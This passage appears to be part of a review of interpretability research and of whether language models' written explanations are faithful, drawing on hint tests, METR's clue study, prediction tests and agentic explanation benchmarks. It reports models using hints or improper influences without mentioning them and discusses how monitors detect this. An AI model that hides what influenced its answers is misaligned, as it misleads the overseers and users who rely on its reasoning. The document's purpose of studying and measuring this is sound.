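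For example, the researchers gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8 without writing a chain of thought, but the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

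The spider direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, 8. To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, so the model apparently used "spider" to work out the number of legs.

The researchers also found a direction for each hidden concept by a separate method, comparing the model's activity on different texts that implied the concept. They then split this direction into a part that the lens could express in a few words and a remainder. The part the lens could express accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting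 through the lens directions. A method designed to rebuild as much of the model's activity as possible could therefore miss the small part that most affects the answer.

The evidence is limited to certain concepts and tasks. The lens covers only concepts that match single entries in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss ideas that take several words to express. The swaps also failed in a substantial minority of cases, even on short questions with a known intermediate step. In another test, researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, and the model's top answer was the predicted one in only 76 of 192 trials.

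The lens may correctly detect a concept that plays no part in the task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" concept with "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude kept writing fluent Spanish when continuing the passage.

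## Whether a language model's written explanations are correct

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its internals, but they can ask it why it gave an answer. Researchers rely on such text too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

A language model can write a convincing case for almost any answer. It can justify approving a loan by citing the applicant's steady income, or refusing the same loan by citing her debts. An explanation's plausibility is therefore little evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Even so, Truss and colleagues found that fluent text can make people trust a prediction more.

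How a written explanation could be faithful depends on when the model wrote it and what it is about:

- **Reasoning before an answer.** The model generates its answer after this text and can use what it has written, so the text can affect the answer. It can also leave out other things that affected it.
- **A justification after an answer.** This text can't have affected an answer that the model has already given. It may still be accurate, if the model has some information about how it reached the answer.
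- **An account of another model.** A lender might ask a language model to explain its credit model. The writer has no direct knowledge of the credit model's workings and depends on its inputs and outputs, or on tools such as SHAP.

### The hint test

The best-known test of reasoning before an answer gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
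2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 60 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 15 of those cases, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes cases where the hint didn't change the answer, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

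The idea that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT means "chain of thought"), Turpin's team built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test how often models acknowledge in their written reasoning that a hint influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

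Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and similar hints. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a second procedure, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. These are the rates for six of the models:

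| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

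The choice of judge also matters within his study. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the keyword procedure and seventh by Claude's judgement. For the hint about the professor, the two methods give faithfulness rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. One likely reason is that reasoning can mention the professor, work through the question as if the remark didn't matter, and still end at the professor's answer. The keyword procedure counts this as faithful, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Young didn't check either procedure against labels written by people, so the rates are better evidence that omissions are common than of their exact frequency.

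Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because any change to a question can change a model's answer. When Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, 186 answers switched to it. With the hint that the model had chosen an option in an earlier conversation, 650 answers switched, and the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in 35.5% of those cases. If 186 of those switches were unrelated to the hint, and so had no influence to report, the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

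Users whose software hides the reasoning are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint in the final answer. A simpler possibility is that they left it out because they were told to select one answer and weren't asked what had influenced them.

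### When the task needs written reasoning

If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its written reasoning is incomplete, but the rest of that reasoning may still be accurate. For example, a model assessing a loan application can act on a note in the file that reads "approve" and never mention the note. It might also have used the applicant's disposable income, which it calculated in its written reasoning.

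*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a model's written reasoning mentions anything at all. Training rewards models for correct answers, so it encourages them to write down intermediate results that they can't compute in one pass through the network. A model can use a simple hint or make some short inferences without writing down an intermediate result. For example, Claude answered the question about the legs of an animal that spins webs without writing "spider".

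METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this idea with hints that were harder to use. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, each with a hint to the answer. One hint gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

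METR identified the clues that a model couldn't solve without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is weaker than the usual one because a model can meet it by showing the steps without admitting that they came from a clue. The models often did this, and by the stricter standard they were unreliable even on complex clues. The steps may be enough for someone checking how a model reached a number, but an auditor checking whether the model used information it shouldn't have needs to know where the steps came from.

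A model's reasoning can also show that it used a clue it never mentions, for example if a correct answer appears without enough work to support it. METR had another language model read only the question, the reasoning and the answer, and decide whether the first model had used a clue. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the others. If only 1 run in 100 used a clue, about four in five alarms would be false, so a developer would still have to investigate them.

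The main limitation is that METR had to prompt the models to use the clues, because the models often ignored them. METR acknowledges that this may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If a model approves a loan after writing that the applicant earns £50,000, a tester could change the figure to £5,000 and let the model continue. If it still approves the loan, the income figure probably had little effect. Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on reasoning varied considerably between tasks, so a good result on arithmetic wouldn't show that a model's reasoning about loans affects its decisions.

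### Predicting the model's next answer

The prediction test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a new case. If a model's explanation for refusing an applicant is her debts, a reader should expect the model to treat a similar applicant with less debt more favourably. The test works for reasoning written before an answer and for justifications written after it, and it doesn't require a hint that changes the model's answer.

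Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests become less useful as models improve and stop following misleading hints. If a model almost never follows a hint, researchers have few cases in which to check its reasoning. But not every recent model has stopped following hints. On average, Young's hints changed 44.6% of the answers of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest models he tested.

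Mayne and colleagues took pairs of similar cases from seven data sets, including medical records, income data and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. A model answered one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the other case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

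If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors work out how the model would answer a new case, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong even with the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

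A gain doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer, because a sensible explanation from any source might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Explained model | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
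| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, since an outsider's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the same gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons any capable model could have suggested for the answer.

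The choice of new cases can also hide an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model refuses people from a certain postcode but says it refuses them because of debt, and most people there have large debts. A reader who uses debt to predict the model's decisions will usually be right. The explanation fails only for people from that postcode with little debt, and a test drawn from real data may include few of them.

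Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether human readers, as well as language models, could better predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions after seeing its explanations. Both predicted more accurately with the explanations, which came from older models such as GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over a justification written afterwards. With a weaker language model as the reader, accuracy rose by 30.2 points with the reasoning and 31.5 points with the justification. With a stronger reader, it rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points.

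The stronger reader gained only half as much because it already predicted fairly well without help. A score on this test therefore depends on both the explanation and its reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design to compare models' own rationales with feature attributions put into words. Such a comparison needs the same readers and the same new cases for both kinds of explanation.

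### Explaining another model

A lender could use a language model as an agent that runs SHAP and other tools on its credit model and explains the results in prose. This makes the tools easier to use, but the agent can also present a misleading attribution confidently. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark to measure this. They trained three players for the survival game Crafter: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The agent being tested must explain a player's behaviour in 41 situations.

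To score an explanation, the researchers have a second language model read it, propose five changes to the game and predict what the player will do after each one. They then make each change, run the player and calculate the share of predictions that were correct. Language models also rate the explanation's fluency.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
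| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Agent with tools and a fixed procedure | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with tests of its claims on the player | 0.46 | 0.97 |

All four language-model methods produced fluent explanations, but only testing the claims made them much more faithful. For example, if a draft says that the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the agent writing the explanation can remove the iron from the game and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the agent drops or rewrites the claim. Asking the agent to review its draft without such tests had almost no effect on faithfulness.

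The score of 0.46 is the share of predictions that came true, not the share of statements in the explanations that were true. The evaluating model can make a wrong prediction from a true statement. For example, "This player prefers diamonds to fighting" may be correct, but the evaluator might wrongly predict that the player will walk left when it first has to walk around a lake. The score also doesn't test statements that imply no action. Each explanation gets its own five predictions, so a modest explanation may face easier tests than an ambitious one. Kim and colleagues say the score is suitable for comparing methods under the same evaluator. They didn't check whether people predict the players better with these explanations.

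The researchers' results on tables of data show why they used a game. On familiar data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model without any tools scored 0.74, while the agent that tested its claims scored 0.70 and chance was 0.5. The language model could guess what any reasonable classifier would do, such as treat high glucose as a sign of diabetes. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important input, the testing agent scored 0.71 and the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. A lender whose credit model behaves unusually therefore can't rely on a language model's general knowledge to explain it.

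### When measures of faithfulness disagree

The conflict between measures that Shanklin and colleagues described for attributions also occurs with written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two measures of faithfulness to four language models' explanations of their own answers on six data sets. On average, about half of the explanations were faithful by one measure and unfaithful by the other.

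One measure averages three checks, including whether the model detects missing information after researchers remove the words it identified as important. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and gives it to the model with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test partly measures how easily text changes the model's answer, because a model that switched in response to any argument would always pass, even if its original explanation was inaccurate.

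Some of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of cutoff. They labelled only the top quarter of scores on the averaged measure as faithful. If three quarters of the explanations counted as faithful on the other measure, the labels would conflict for at least half of them, even if both measures ranked the explanations identically. The result is a good reason to distrust a claim that a certain percentage of explanations is faithful unless it comes with the measure and the cutoff. It is weaker evidence that the measures would rank explanations differently.

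### What readers and developers can infer

A written explanation is most useful as a list of claims to check. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant owes £30,000, the loan officer can look up the debt. This shows whether the applicant owes the money, but not whether the debt led to the refusal. To find that out, she can run the same file with a smaller debt and see whether the decision changes. The applicant's postcode may also have affected the decision, even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

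A developer can learn more from reasoning that mentions an improper influence than from reasoning that doesn't. An applicant's postcode can influence a decision without appearing in the model's reasoning, and the more often this happens, the less the developer should be reassured when the reasoning doesn't mention it. The loan officer who saw only sensible reasons in a LIME explanation had the same problem.

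The developer has to estimate that rate for the model in use, because it can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A lender that switches models should therefore repeat its tests, using copies of real files that differ only in the postcode, before it relies on the new model's reasoning to reveal the same fault.
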